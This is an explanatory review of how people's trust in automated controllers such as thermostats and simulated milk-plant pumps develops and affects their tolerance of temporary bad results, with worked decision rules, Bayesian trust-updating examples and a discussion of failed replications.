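# How trust in an automated controller grows, and how it affects people's tolerance of temporary bad results

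## What it means to trust a controller while conditions are bad

An automated controller is a device or program that measures a condition and acts to bring it to a wanted value. Examples include room thermostats and insulin pumps that set their own dose. All controllers sometimes leave conditions bad, or make them worse, before correcting them. The people who depend on a controller can wait or step in, and how much they trust it may affect which they do.

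An occupant comes home to a 17 °C living room on a day when it is 9 °C outdoors and sets the thermostat to 21 °C. This is the setpoint, the value the controller is trying to reach. The heating comes on at once, but the room needs about 40 minutes to get there. Until then it is in an excursion, a temporary departure from the wanted condition that the controller may or may not correct. The occupant can put up with the cold, or she can turn the dial to 25 °C in the hope of warming the room faster. Turning the dial is an override, a user action that replaces or changes what the controller is doing.

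Forty minutes is an ordinary time for a heater to warm a room. In the tests behind *Heating science*, an article by the New Zealand consumer organisation Consumer NZ, the fastest 2.4 kW heater took 25 minutes to warm a windowless, insulated room, and several models had not warmed it to 18 °C after two hours at full power. Heating takes this long because the heater has to warm the walls, floor and ceiling as well as the air, while heat leaks out.

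The arithmetic for the living room is short. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of controllers for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), simulate a room that full heating would eventually lift 20 °C above the outdoor temperature. The room has a time constant of 90 minutes, and 3 minutes pass before the heating has any effect. With 9 °C outdoors, such a room would end up at 29 °C if the heating never stopped, and after the initial delay its temperature follows

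$$T(t) = 29 - (29 - 17)\,e^{-t/90}$$

with $t$ in minutes. It reaches 21 °C at $t \approx 36.5$, so a little under 40 minutes after the occupant set the thermostat. Halfway through the wait it is at about 19 °C.

A simple thermostat only switches the heating on or off, so turning the dial to 25 °C changes none of this. The room still passes 21 °C at the 40-minute mark and then goes on warming for another hour. Citizens Advice's *Save money heating your home*, a British charity's guide, gives households the same warning: a higher setting uses more energy and does not heat the home faster. (Some controllers do run the heating harder when the gap to the setpoint is larger. With those the dial can help, unless the heating is already at full output.)

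### Where poor interim results come from

In the living room, the controller does the right thing immediately, but the room takes time to warm up. Simple programmable thermostats lengthen the wait because they start heating only at the scheduled hour. Google's *Early-On*, a help page for its Nest thermostats, describes a feature that starts heating in advance to compensate. Google also explains that when a user picks a new temperature by hand, the thermostat shows roughly how long the home will take to reach it. That estimate helps the occupant tell a slow system from a broken one.

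Overshoot is a different problem, in which the controller takes the room temperature past the setpoint. Radiators stay full of hot water after the heating switches off, so the room keeps warming. A simple thermostat also needs a gap between its switch-on and switch-off temperatures, or it would switch constantly and wear out the equipment. When Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated a thermostat with a 1 °C gap, the room temperature varied by about 1.7 °C.

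More refined controllers can overshoot much further. Many of them keep a running total of past error and add heat in proportion to it, which removes small lasting shortfalls. If the heating plant shuts down overnight while the controller stays active, that total grows all night, and in the morning the heating runs at full power long after the room is warm. When Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated this, the room overshot its 21 °C setpoint by more than 6 °C and had not recovered when the simulation ended. With a standard correction to the running total, the overshoot stayed below half a degree. Up to 21 °C, the two mornings would feel much the same to someone in the room, but being patient with the controller would be worthwhile only on the morning with the correction.

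A learning controller develops its rules from the results of its actions, and it may have to try settings that turn out badly. Google's *Nest Thermostat Temperature Adjustment Features* describes the Seasonal Savings programme, which makes small changes, typically up to 2 °F (about 1 °C), to a household's heating or cooling schedule for three weeks and responds when the user corrects them. The programme uses these corrections to detect what the household dislikes, so people who put up with a chilly evening without changing the setting may get more chilly evenings.

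A learning controller can perform badly even when it isn't experimenting. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a controller based on reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves through feedback on its own actions, for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. They had found only 43 days of earlier published tests of such controllers in homes. The controller initially gave temperature almost no weight and kept the house cold. The occupants sent in a discomfort report on the second day, and the controller quickly shifted its priorities towards comfort. It chose the actions its initially poor model rated best and, as the researchers point out, was not experimenting. Language models have also begun to run heating and cooling. *ThermoLLM* cites an office trial in which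 one cut comfort dissatisfaction by 26.3%, but only four of the 66 studies that Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* had reached even a pilot.

Finally, a controller may deliberately make conditions worse for a later gain. Some electricity companies reward households for using less power at peak hours. Under one such scheme, Rush Hour Rewards, the thermostat can move the temperature by up to 4 °F (about 2.2 °C) for three to four hours, according to Google, sometimes after heating or cooling the home in advance. The household bears the discomfort, though much of the gain goes to the grid. Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, cite a 2017 industry report that found up to 30% of households in such programmes override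 the change.

### Trust, reliance and tolerance

The engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1975 that trust might shape how people deal with automation, much as it shapes how they deal with each other. Lee and See developed this idea in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on both kinds of trust. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when they are uncertain and exposed to harm. The occupant in the living room is in this position, because she does not know for certain that the heat is coming and will be cold if it isn't.

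Lee and See describe three bases for trust in automation. The first is performance, which is what the automation does and has done, such as warming the room every previous evening this winter. The second is process, which is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Someone who knows that radiators heat a room slowly has a reason to expect a lag. The third is purpose, which is why the designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

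Which basis of trust matters depends on why conditions are bad. For a slow warm-up, a good record is probably enough. A new learning controller has no record, so its owner has to rely on the maker's description of what it is for. Lee and See report that this can work, at least at first, citing an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of trust based on purpose. In a peak-hour programme, everything may be working as intended, and the household is more likely to have doubts about who benefits. Lee and See also argue that trust is fairly stable when it rests on several bases but can collapse quickly when it rests on only one.

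Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the task to the controller. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude, because reliance also depends on workload, perceived risk and people's confidence in their own ability. An occupant who trusts her thermostat completely may still override it when there is a newborn in the room, while another who distrusts hers may be too busy to touch it. Researchers commonly measure trust with questionnaires and reliance with records of overrides, and the two may not agree.

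Tolerance is narrower than reliance. It is how long or severe an excursion a person notices and accepts without intervening. Someone who sleeps through a cold night relies on the thermostat for eight hours but tolerates nothing, because she never notices the cold. People can also have discomfort to tolerate when the thermostat measures no excursion. Two of the three discomfort reports in the Indiana house came when the room was at 18 °C, which was both the setpoint and the temperature the occupants had said they wanted at that hour.

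Trust can also be too high or too low. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do. A well-calibrated occupant would wait out an ordinary warm-up but intervene on the morning when the running total has gone wrong. This is hard to learn, partly because people find out what automation can do mainly by relying on it. An occupant who turns the dial up after ten minutes every evening never sees the room reach 21 °C without her help, and when it gets warm she may well think that turning the dial was the reason.

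### Two routes to a late override

Suppose the boiler fails to light one evening, and the occupant steps in after 50 minutes. Her trust in the heating could have caused that delay in two ways.

The time from the start of an excursion until the person notices it is the detection delay. The time from noticing until the person overrides the controller, or until the excursion ends, is the waiting time, and only this part involves tolerance. If a woman overrides her heating 50 minutes after the room starts to get cold, she may have felt the cold after 5 minutes, assumed that the heating was dealing with it, and waited another 45. Or she may have stopped paying attention to the heating months ago because it always works, noticed the cold only after 48 minutes, and acted within two.

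*Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019), which uses data from about 27,000 smart thermostats, measures the interval between one setpoint change and the manual change that follows, and calls it the "time to discomfort". Some of these intervals are close to zero because the person heard the thermostat switch or was expecting it to. Most are longer, and the records alone do not show how much of each interval passed before the person noticed the change and how much they spent putting up with it.

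The two delays have different explanations. A person who waits has judged that the controller will probably recover and that stepping in is not worth it yet, a judgement theorists have written as a formal rule. A person who fails to notice the excursion has made no judgement about it. Lee and See note that people may check highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even when occasional faults occur. Too little checking is usually called complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Infrequent checking can be warranted because checking takes effort, and Lee and See cite Moray's argument that a person who rarely checks a reliable system may be striking the best available balance.

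Someone who is waiting can also change her mind as the room gets colder, but someone who isn't looking can't react until she notices the problem. She will usually notice a cold room sooner or later, but she may not notice rising blood glucose for some hours. A person's patience with a thermostat is therefore probably a weak guide to how she would fare with an insulin pump.

### Other reasons for leaving a controller alone

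A person who leaves the dial alone for 40 minutes may trust the heating, but there are at least five other explanations. Researchers have to rule these out before they can attribute the behavior to trust.

People can also become more patient through adaptation, in which the body or mind gets used to a condition so that it feels less bad whoever controls it. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies, lists acclimatisation and expectation among the factors that change how people judge the same measured temperature. If adaptation alone explained this patience, people would become just as patient with a wood stove they light themselves.

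Perceived control, the belief that one could change a condition if one wished, is harder to rule out. Korus-Du and colleagues report that it can make people more accepting before they have changed anything. An occupant with a working dial and a reliable boiler has both perceived control and grounds for trust, so an experimenter would have to vary the dial and the boiler's track record separately to distinguish their effects.

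A person who leaves the controls alone may seem patient when she is actually resigned. She expects no improvement and has given up trying to get one, so she may score very low on trust and still never touch the controls. People may also leave the controls alone because they can't afford more heating. Korus-Du and colleagues warn that researchers can mistake harmful underheating in poor households for successful energy saving. Household rules about who may change the thermostat could also keep people from adjusting it.

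People may also leave a controller alone because overriding it takes effort. Turning a dial is easy, but leaving Rush Hour Rewards altogether can take up to 24 hours to go through, and participants in such programmes usually lose their reward if they override. Pathak and colleagues sent short phone surveys to people in 20 homes in Colorado and Massachusetts, asking what they had just changed and why. Of the 220 motives the residents gave, 47% were at least partly about something other than temperature. Convenience ("Too busy") was one of these, but it rarely came up. The surveys mostly reached people who had just made a change, so they are a poor way to count people who were put off by the effort.

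The last explanation is that the person does not know she can override the controller. Korus-Du and colleagues describe residents who remain confused by learning thermostats, and a user who cannot tell which program is changing the temperature may not know what to switch off. A simple check would be to tell people how to override the controller and see whether they still wait.

Overrides are as hard to interpret as their absence. Korus-Du and colleagues note that people may override a controller because it predicted wrongly, they want a say, the household has reached a compromise, a vulnerable resident needs care, or the schedule costs too much to run. Only some of these reasons involve a loss of trust.

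## Theories of why trust makes people wait

When the occupant of the cold living room decides to wait, she does so because she expects the heating to warm it. Theories of trust in automation differ on where this expectation comes from, and few give any idea of how confident she would need to be for waiting to make sense.

### Muir's three stages

Muir proposed in 1987 and again in 1994 that trust in a machine grows much as trust between people does. She expected it to develop in three stages, predictability, dependability and then faith, which she took from Rempel, Holmes and Zanna's research on close relationships. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) gives her definitions. Predictability is the perceived consistency of the machine's behaviour in a given situation. Dependability is a judgement that one can rely on the machine as a whole. Faith is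 the expectation that it will perform in future situations, beyond what its past behaviour can show. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for European air traffic management, describes a progression from specific behaviours to the character behind them, and then to convictions about the future.

The difference between the stages becomes clear when the controller does something new. Suppose a living room has stayed at 21 °C every evening since October, but one February evening it drops to 18 °C while the occupant is sitting in it. She can't tell whether the power company has started a peak-hour event, a learning controller is trying a lower setting, or the boiler has failed.

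If her trust has only reached predictability, she knows what the heating does on an ordinary evening. Her record of good evenings is little help on an unusual one like this, so she would probably override quickly. If she has reached dependability, she thinks of the heating as a reliable system and would give it some time, though less if the room did something a reliable system shouldn't cause. If she has reached faith, she would wait even without a precedent. Faith brings the most patience but also the most risk, because she would wait even if the boiler had died.

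These forecasts follow from Muir's definitions, but she and Moray tested the order of the stages instead. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), they had people run a simulated milk-pasteurising plant and rate both their overall trust and its supposed components. People's trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. The stages came in the reverse of the expected order. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at the start, then dependability, and predictability only at the end.

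Later experiments supported neither order. Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant in software and tested it with twelve male students, more than the original study had. Dependability was the best predictor of trust from the beginning and generally remained so, and a driving-simulator experiment gave much the same result. In a third experiment, with engineering students, dependability was again mostly the best predictor, but faith predicted trust better when the students felt they understood how all the plant's subsystems worked. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020) also found neither Muir's order nor its reverse. When a dozen people rate three rather similar qualities, small differences can decide which one predicts best, so these results are too weak to show that trust starts with dependability instead of faith.

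Lee and See treat the three components as kinds of information that a person may or may not have, and argue that trust develops from whichever kinds are available. They point out that Muir and Moray's operators started with a description of the automation's purpose, which would explain why faith came first. They also cite a study in which people thought that a television set carrying only news had better content than a general one.

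If Lee and See are right, how long someone has owned a thermostat poorly predicts how she will react to an unfamiliar temperature excursion. A new owner who has read about peak-hour events may tolerate one on her first evening, while an owner of ten years whose evenings have always been warm may not.

### Trust as extended control

*Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021) draws on active inference, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and tries to keep surprises small. It can do this by changing its expectations or by changing the world. An occupant who expected a warm room and finds a cold one can decide that the heating needs longer than she thought, or she can try to warm the room herself.

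On this theory, people feel that they control their own arm because its movements match their predictions. Schoeller and colleagues extend the idea to machines. When a person can predict how a machine will respond to what she does, she begins to treat it as an extension of herself, and trust is her confidence in those predictions. (The prediction has to be of something good. Being certain that the boiler will fail isn't trust.)

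Confidence leads people to wait because it lets them plan further ahead. An occupant who is sure how the heating responds can count on a warm room by eight o'clock, start cooking, and treat the cold in the meantime as part of the plan. An occupant who is unsure can plan only a few steps ahead, and Schoeller and colleagues expect such a person to fall back on habitual responses, which in a cold room might mean turning the dial or lighting a stove.

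In their theory, people feel good when a mismatch shrinks faster than they expected and bad when it grows unexpectedly. Two people in rooms at 19 °C could therefore feel quite different if one room is warming faster than its owner expected and the other has stalled. Good controllers may make people less patient, because users come to expect the speed of correction they are used to. Someone with a fast system may be more upset when a room warms slowly one evening than someone who has lived with old radiators for years.

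This theory has no experiment behind it, and the researchers call their formulation "somewhat hypothetical". They leave open whether trust corresponds to confidence about how the machine will respond, what its behaviour means, or which course of action to take. They suggest fitting the model to people's choices in controlled exchanges, estimating each kind of confidence for each person, and seeing which estimate matches established trust measures.

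The idea that trust is a sense of control would also be hard to test with a thermostat, because trust would then be very close to perceived control. An experimenter who gave some people a working dial and others a reliable boiler might strengthen the same feeling in both groups.

### A rule for waiting or stepping in

Neither theory gives a figure for how much trust is enough. The simple rule below does, but it is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model or a finding.

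Say that the living room is at 19 °C, halfway through its warm-up, and there is a fan heater in the hall cupboard. The occupant can fetch it or go on waiting. Let

- $c$ be the cost of each minute of discomfort,
- $R$ the time the controller needs to recover, if it is going to,
- $M$ the total cost of overriding now, which is the effort plus the discomfort until the override works,
- $w$ how long she will wait before judging again (at least as long as $R$), and
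- $p$ her belief that the controller will recover.

Overriding costs $M$. If she waits and the controller recovers, she pays $cR$. If it doesn't, she has been cold for $w$ minutes and still has to fetch the heater, so she pays $cw + M$. Waiting is better on average when

$$p\,cR + (1-p)(cw + M) < M,$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{cw}{M - cR}, \quad \text{provided } M > cR.$$

Waiting is better for a person on average if the odds that the controller will recover are greater than what she loses by waiting for one that fails, divided by what she saves by waiting for one that works.

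If we measure both discomfort and bother in minutes of ordinary discomfort, then $c = 1$. The controller needs 20 minutes, and she will judge again after 30. Using the fan heater is as bad as 30 minutes of discomfort, with 15 for the bother of fetching it and 15 for being cold until it helps. The odds have to be better than 30 to 10, so $p$ must exceed 0.75.

| Change to the example | Belief in recovery needed before waiting pays |
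|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| She judges again after 20 minutes, not 30 | 0.67 |
| The fan heater is in the loft, so $M$ is 50 | 0.50 |
| There is a baby in the room and each minute counts double | 0.92 |
| Overriding late costs 20 more than overriding now | 0.83 |
| The fan heater is beside her and takes no effort, so $M$ is 15 | Waiting never pays |

In the last row, overriding is effortless and faster than the controller, so no amount of trust justifies waiting. An occupant who switches the heater on may be certain that the heating would have recovered in 20 minutes, but not want to be cold for the extra five minutes.

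Someone with a belief of 0.7 should wait if the heater is in the loft and override if it is in the cupboard. An observer who doesn't know how much effort overriding takes can't judge how much that person trusts the heating by whether they wait.

The harm done by overriding late can affect how much trust a person needs in order to wait. Half an hour in a cold room does little damage, but an insulin user whose glucose keeps rising may find it harder to correct later, so she would need more confidence in the controller to wait equally long.

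People need less trust to wait when they can judge the controller again sooner, because they lose less if it fails. This helps only if they know when results should recover. A thermostat that shows how long the home will take to warm up, as Google's does, could therefore make people more willing to wait without increasing their trust in it.

The rule also implies that, if nothing else changes her mind, she should override at the start or soon after the recovery was due, and seldom in between. Ten minutes into the wait, with ten to go, the odds she needs have fallen to 20 to 20, so a belief of 0.5 is enough for her to keep waiting. If the room is still cold after the expected recovery time, her belief should drop sharply.

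### Learning from recoveries and failures

The belief $p$ has to come from somewhere, and experience is the obvious source. Someone with no idea how often the heating recovers could treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians write this starting point as a Beta(1,1) distribution, and its average is even odds. After $s$ recoveries and $f$ failures, the estimate becomes

$$p = \frac{1 + s}{2 + s + f}.$$

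Three recoveries raise trust from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.75 and then 0.8, which is high enough for the person to wait in the unchanged example. One failure then lowers it to 0.67. Two more recoveries return it to 0.75, where waiting and overriding are equally good, and a third recovery raises it above that threshold.

The failure lowered the estimate by 0.13, while the recovery just before it had raised it by only 0.05. Experimenters often find that failures change trust more than successes do. This calculation produces such a gap without assuming that she especially dreads failure, because she already expected success and so learned more from a failure.

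In the example, however, the occupant sees recoveries only if she waits. Under the rule, she overrides at 0.5, and if she does that every evening, she stays at 0.5. At 0.67 after the failure, she needs three more recoveries to start waiting again, but she can't see them while she keeps overriding. Lee and See suggest that this difficulty may be one reason why trust doesn't fully return after a faulty machine improves. They also argue that small differences in initial trust can lead one person to automatic control and another to manual control.

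To start waiting, she needs either a belief above the threshold that didn't come from her own record or some other reason to wait. The maker's description might provide the belief. Otherwise, she might wait because she is asleep or out during the first few excursions, or because she wants to find out what the heating can do and accepts a bad evening in return for better decisions later.

How much one evening changes her mind also depends on how much evidence she began with. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use the general form of the same formula as a benchmark:

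$$p = \frac{n p_0 + s}{n + s + f},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting belief and $n$ is the number of observations it is worth. The occupant above had $p_0 = 0.5$ and $n = 2$. If she had begun with even odds worth ten observations, she would have needed eleven recoveries in a row to pass 0.75. If she had reached 0.8 through experience worth fifty observations, one failure would have left her at 0.78, and she would still be waiting.

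People's reported beliefs follow this formula less smoothly than in the example. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw an AI system's answer to a grammar, travel-planning or image question, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then reported how likely the system was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials the reported belief did not change. Overall, the reports moved about half as far as the formula predicts, but those that did change moved about 95% as far. The gap between the outcome and the person's prior belief helped predict whether a report would change.

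If trust in a heating system works in the same way, another warm evening may leave a person's trust at 0.8, while a failure is surprising enough to change it. People in the experiment whose reports stayed the same may still have changed their minds slightly and rounded to the same number. Also, none of them had to put up with anything unpleasant while waiting for the answer.

### Trust as a hidden state

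Some models treat trust as a hidden condition that researchers can infer only from behaviour, rather than giving the person a running estimate. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the true state is hidden, each observation is a clue to it, and the next state depends only on the present one and on what happens now. The person's trust and workload are each either low or high. Researchers infer trust from whether the person agrees with a recommendation, and workload from how long they take to respond.

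To fit the model, the researchers had people search simulated buildings for gunmen with the help of a robot that surveyed each building first. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. In the model, a person's chance of moving between low and high trust depends on what the robot recommends, whether its last recommendation was right, and how much information it displays.

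A two-state model differs from the beta formula in how much a long record protects trust. Under the beta formula, an occupant who has seen 300 recoveries barely reacts to one failure. In a two-state model, someone whose trust is high is equally likely to lose it after a failure whether they have had three good experiences or 300. An experiment could distinguish the models by giving people records of different lengths and then the same failure. Kelly and colleagues report that in Lee and Moray's time-series model only the latest one or two experiences affect trust, which is closer to the two-state model.

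The waiting rule also shows a weakness in using agreement as evidence of trust. With those times, light armour is the better choice only if the participant is more than 80% sure that the building is empty. Someone who thinks the robot is right 70% of the time should therefore ignore its advice to wear light armour. Following its advice to wear heavy armour adds only four seconds, so even someone with little trust in the robot might well do so. Akash and colleagues assume that agreement is equally good evidence of trust in both cases.

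Akash and colleagues wanted to build a controller that estimates a person's trust and workload and adjusts its display to suit. They vary the amount of information shown because more of it can raise trust but also takes effort to read. They tested three such policies on people, against an aid that never adapted, and report that adjusting the display can improve the joint performance of person and machine. A thermostat could do something similar, explaining a cold spell only to people who seem about to override it.

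*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) surveys other recent models. In one, by Guo and colleagues, people learn from their teammates' experience as well as their own. That offers a way out of the trap above, because an occupant who always overrides the controller can still hear from her husband that the room warmed up without her stepping in. Zahedi and colleagues built trust into a decision process so that a robot can account for a person's trust when it plans.

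In Kalluri's simulation of human-robot teams, trust was highest when the robot was unreliable and only a third of tasks succeeded. Kalluri uses this result to argue that calibration should be measured separately from trust. But no people took part, so the result may also come from how the model lets communication and transparency rebuild trust.

None of these models includes an excursion. The person in them accepts or rejects something, or succeeds or fails, and then moves on to the next case. A model of waiting would need to include the time until an override among its observations. It would also need another hidden state for whether the person has noticed the problem, because people may check a trusted controller less often. The rule above also leaves out noticing, since it starts when the occupant feels the cold.

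### Feelings and habit

Lee and See doubt that people decide how much to trust by calculation. They accept that weighing costs and probabilities gives a useful standard for how much trust would be right, but argue that, as an account of how people think, it overstates their mental capacity and leaves out emotion. They think emotion influences reasoning about trust more than reasoning influences emotion.

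Some of their evidence comes from a gambling task. Before healthy players could say which choices were risky, they began to avoid them and showed a bodily stress response when about to make one. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, who could still reason normally, did much worse at the task. An occupant might likewise reach for the fan heater just because the boiler is silent, before she has formed any view of its reliability. Lee and See quote a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable once a computer system had separated him from both.

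Feelings could also change the costs in the rule. If Schoeller and colleagues are right that people feel bad when a correction falls behind expectations, then an occupant who trusts the heating may find the same cold room less unpleasant. Suppose her trust halves the cost of each minute. The total cost of using the fan heater is then 22.5, and the belief she needs drops from 0.75 to about 0.55. Trust would then make her more willing to wait in two ways, by raising her confidence in a recovery and by making the wait easier to bear. An experimenter would have to ask people how uncomfortable they are as well as what they expect to happen.

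If people act out of habit, $p$ matters even less. Someone who has turned up the thermostat on coming home every evening for years may do it without predicting anything, and someone else may leave it alone for the same reason. Lee and See describe both trust and reliance as having inertia. One way to detect a habit would be to make overriding easier, for instance by moving the fan heater from the loft to the living room. People who are weighing up their options should then override more, while people who are waiting out of habit should keep waiting, at least for a while.

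## Laboratory experiments on trust after faults and recoveries

Under the beta formula, a failure can lower trust by more than the previous success raised it, and a run of good results gradually restores trust. Researchers began to measure such changes around 1990, and much of the early work used a simulated dairy.

### The milk plant

In Jieun Lee's version of Muir and Moray's plant, raw milk runs into a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater. Milk that comes out at between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the first vat. The operators try to pasteurise as much as possible without letting the first vat run empty, which shuts the plant down. They set the heater's steam by hand. For the pump, they can either type in a flow rate or use an automatic controller that matches the flow to the milk coming in.

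Jieun Lee put faults in the pump and in the display that showed its flow rate. Some pumps delivered exactly the flow requested, some always delivered 10% too much, and some missed by a random amount, usually less than 2%. The display could be accurate, 10% too high or randomly wrong. After each run, operators marked a 100 mm line to answer questions such as "To what extent do you trust the pump?"

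The thermostat in the slow-warming living room is working correctly, but a faulty pump is not, and waiting won't fix it. The plant experiments are therefore better evidence of how people respond after a controller fails than of how they wait for a working one to produce results.

### A fault that doesn't go away

John Lee and Neville Moray used the plant in a study published in 1992. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) summarises the procedure. The plant had two pumps and a heater, each of which operators could run by hand or automatically. Operators did 10 training runs and 50 experimental runs over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each run. A pump began to respond wrongly on run 26 and again on run 40. Trust rose a little while the pump worked and fell a lot after each fault.

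Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model, in which trust after one run depends on trust after the previous run, on how much milk the plant produced and on whether there was a fault. A simple equation of this type is

$$T_t = \phi\,T_{t-1} + a P_t - b F_t + k,$$

where $T_t$ is trust after run $t$, $P_t$ is the output, $F_t$ is 1 if there was a fault and 0 if there wasn't, and $a$, $b$ and $k$ are constants. The number $\phi$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of a change in trust carries over to the next run.

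Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\phi = 0.6$ and a fault lowers trust by 2 points. If the fault lasts one run and output doesn't change, trust is 2 points lower after that run, then 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 points lower after the next three. A model with a lag of only one run can therefore produce effects that last for several. In his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), John Lee found that the effects of faults spread over several runs.

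If the fault stays, the same equation predicts that trust keeps falling, to 2 points down after the first run, 3.2 after the second, and eventually 5. But according to Jieun Lee, the operators' trust was lowest when the fault first appeared and could recover while the fault continued, though not to its earlier level.

One explanation is that operators learned to work around the fault. Output would then rise again, which would raise trust in the equation. Similarly, an occupant whose thermostat always leaves the living room 2 °C too cold could set it to 23 °C to get 21 °C. She might come to trust it quite well because its error is predictable. But she would no longer have a cold room to tolerate, so this kind of recovery isn't evidence that people grow more patient with bad results.

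### Self-confidence and manual control

In his thesis, John Lee also studied when operators switch to manual control. Trust alone was not enough to explain this, because people who distrust a controller may distrust their own skill even more. In his second experiment, operators rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. A time-series model that used both ratings and a constant for each operator's personal preference accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the three automatic controllers. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults. The personal preferences also matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation, so part of the model's success came from differences in how much operators liked automation to begin with.

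In the waiting rule, self-confidence changes $M$, the total cost of overriding now. In the original example $M$ was 30, and the occupant needed a belief of 0.75 that the heating would recover. If she is sure she can warm the room quickly with the fan heater, she might put $M$ at 25, and waiting is then better only if her belief is above 0.86. If she doubts that the heater will do much, she might put $M$ at 40 and wait with a belief of just over 0.6. Two people with the same trust in a boiler could therefore behave differently.

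Operators also tended to stay with manual control once they had it. In Lee and Moray (1992), *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. When disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, and some kept manual control until the simulated plant failed catastrophically. Switching to automatic took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so the effort of switching can't explain this.

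These operators tolerated bad results, but they were producing the results themselves. An experiment on tolerance would therefore need a comparison group who face the same bad results under their own control. Otherwise, an experimenter could mistake a general reluctance to change course for patience with the machine.

### Constant errors, random errors and a failed replication

*Trust in automation. Part II*, the 1996 paper in which Muir and Moray tested Muir's stages, reports that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. If heating works the same way, a harmless overshoot that corrects itself could still reduce people's trust in the thermostat.

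Operators who distrusted one function of a component also trusted its other functions less, but their trust in an independent component of the same plant did not fall. Similarly, an occupant who has seen her thermostat overshoot might begin to doubt the temperature on its screen but still trust the water heater.

Muir and Moray also compared constant errors with random ones. Jieun Lee reports that operators' trust tended to grow with experience if the pump had no error or a constant one, but not if its error was random. This makes sense if people can learn to allow for a pump that always delivers 10% too much, but not for one that is off by a different amount each time, even if those errors are smaller.

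A 2021 replication by Jieun Lee and colleagues did not reproduce these patterns. FORRT, a group that promotes open and reproducible research, lists it in an atlas of replications as the only attempt to replicate *Trust in automation. Part II*, and records the outcome as failed. Twelve students trained on the plant for at least eight sessions and then ran nine versions of it, one for each combination of pump and display. Three let the vat run empty, and Jieun Lee dropped their data, so the results below come from the other nine students.

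| | Muir and Moray | Jieun Lee's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of pump errors on overall trust | Lowered it | No clear effect |
| Effect of display errors on overall trust | Lowered it | Random errors lowered it, from 83 to 75 out of 100 |
| Trust over repeated runs, constant pump error | Rose | No clear change |
| Trust over repeated runs, random pump error | Did not rise | Rose slightly, from 77 to 80 |
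| What trust mostly reflected | Whether the pump produced the flow requested | Whether the pump did its job in the plant as a whole |
| Time on automatic control | 12% | 64% |
| Trust and use of automation | Strongly related | Weakly related (correlation 0.31) |
| Trust and monitoring | Less monitoring with more trust | Not measured |

The reversal for constant and random errors is probably noise. The differences were tiny, and a Bayesian test favoured, by about 100 to 1, the hypothesis that trust changed over time in the same way for all pumps. The replication therefore gives no good reason to believe that random errors build trust, but the original claim now rests on a small experiment that failed to replicate.

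The students may also have missed some of the faults, and people are unlikely to lose trust over a fault they haven't noticed. Nine of the twelve noticed errors, but they couldn't tell whether these were in the pump or the display. Jieun Lee points out that her pump ran at 20 litres per second by default, while a picture in the original paper shows 80. A 10% error at 80 would be four times as large in litres per second, so Muir and Moray's operators may have found it easier to spot.

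The correlation of 0.31 comes from 324 runs by only nine people. Three of them used manual control throughout, and another three left the pump on automatic throughout, whatever was wrong with the plant. These six people's choice of control could not have followed changes in their trust from run to run. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect differences between people who like automation and people who don't.

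The conclusion that faults lower trust has held up best, mainly because later experiments have found the same effect in tasks quite unlike the milk plant. The link between trust and use has also held up, in a weaker form. The order of Muir's stages has not, and neither has the claim that trust mainly reflects competence, although the two qualities in the table's fifth row overlap so much that they are hard to separate. The replication recorded only what operators did with the controls, so it did not test whether operators who trust the automation check it less often. The evidence for that comes from Muir and Moray and from John Lee's fourth experiment, in which operators checked automation more often when they didn't trust it.

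### Trust from one event to the next

Participants in the milk plant studies rated their trust after whole runs. Later experiments collect ratings after each event, which shows in more detail how trust falls and recovers.

Jieun Lee cites an experiment by Kraus and colleagues in which 31 people played Tetris while a simulated car drove them along a motorway. The car twice reached a limit of its system and asked the driver to take the wheel. For about half of the drivers, it also malfunctioned midway, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. These drivers' average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, and returned to 5.7 after the car had overtaken one more vehicle without trouble. By then, they trusted it about as much as drivers who had seen no malfunction.

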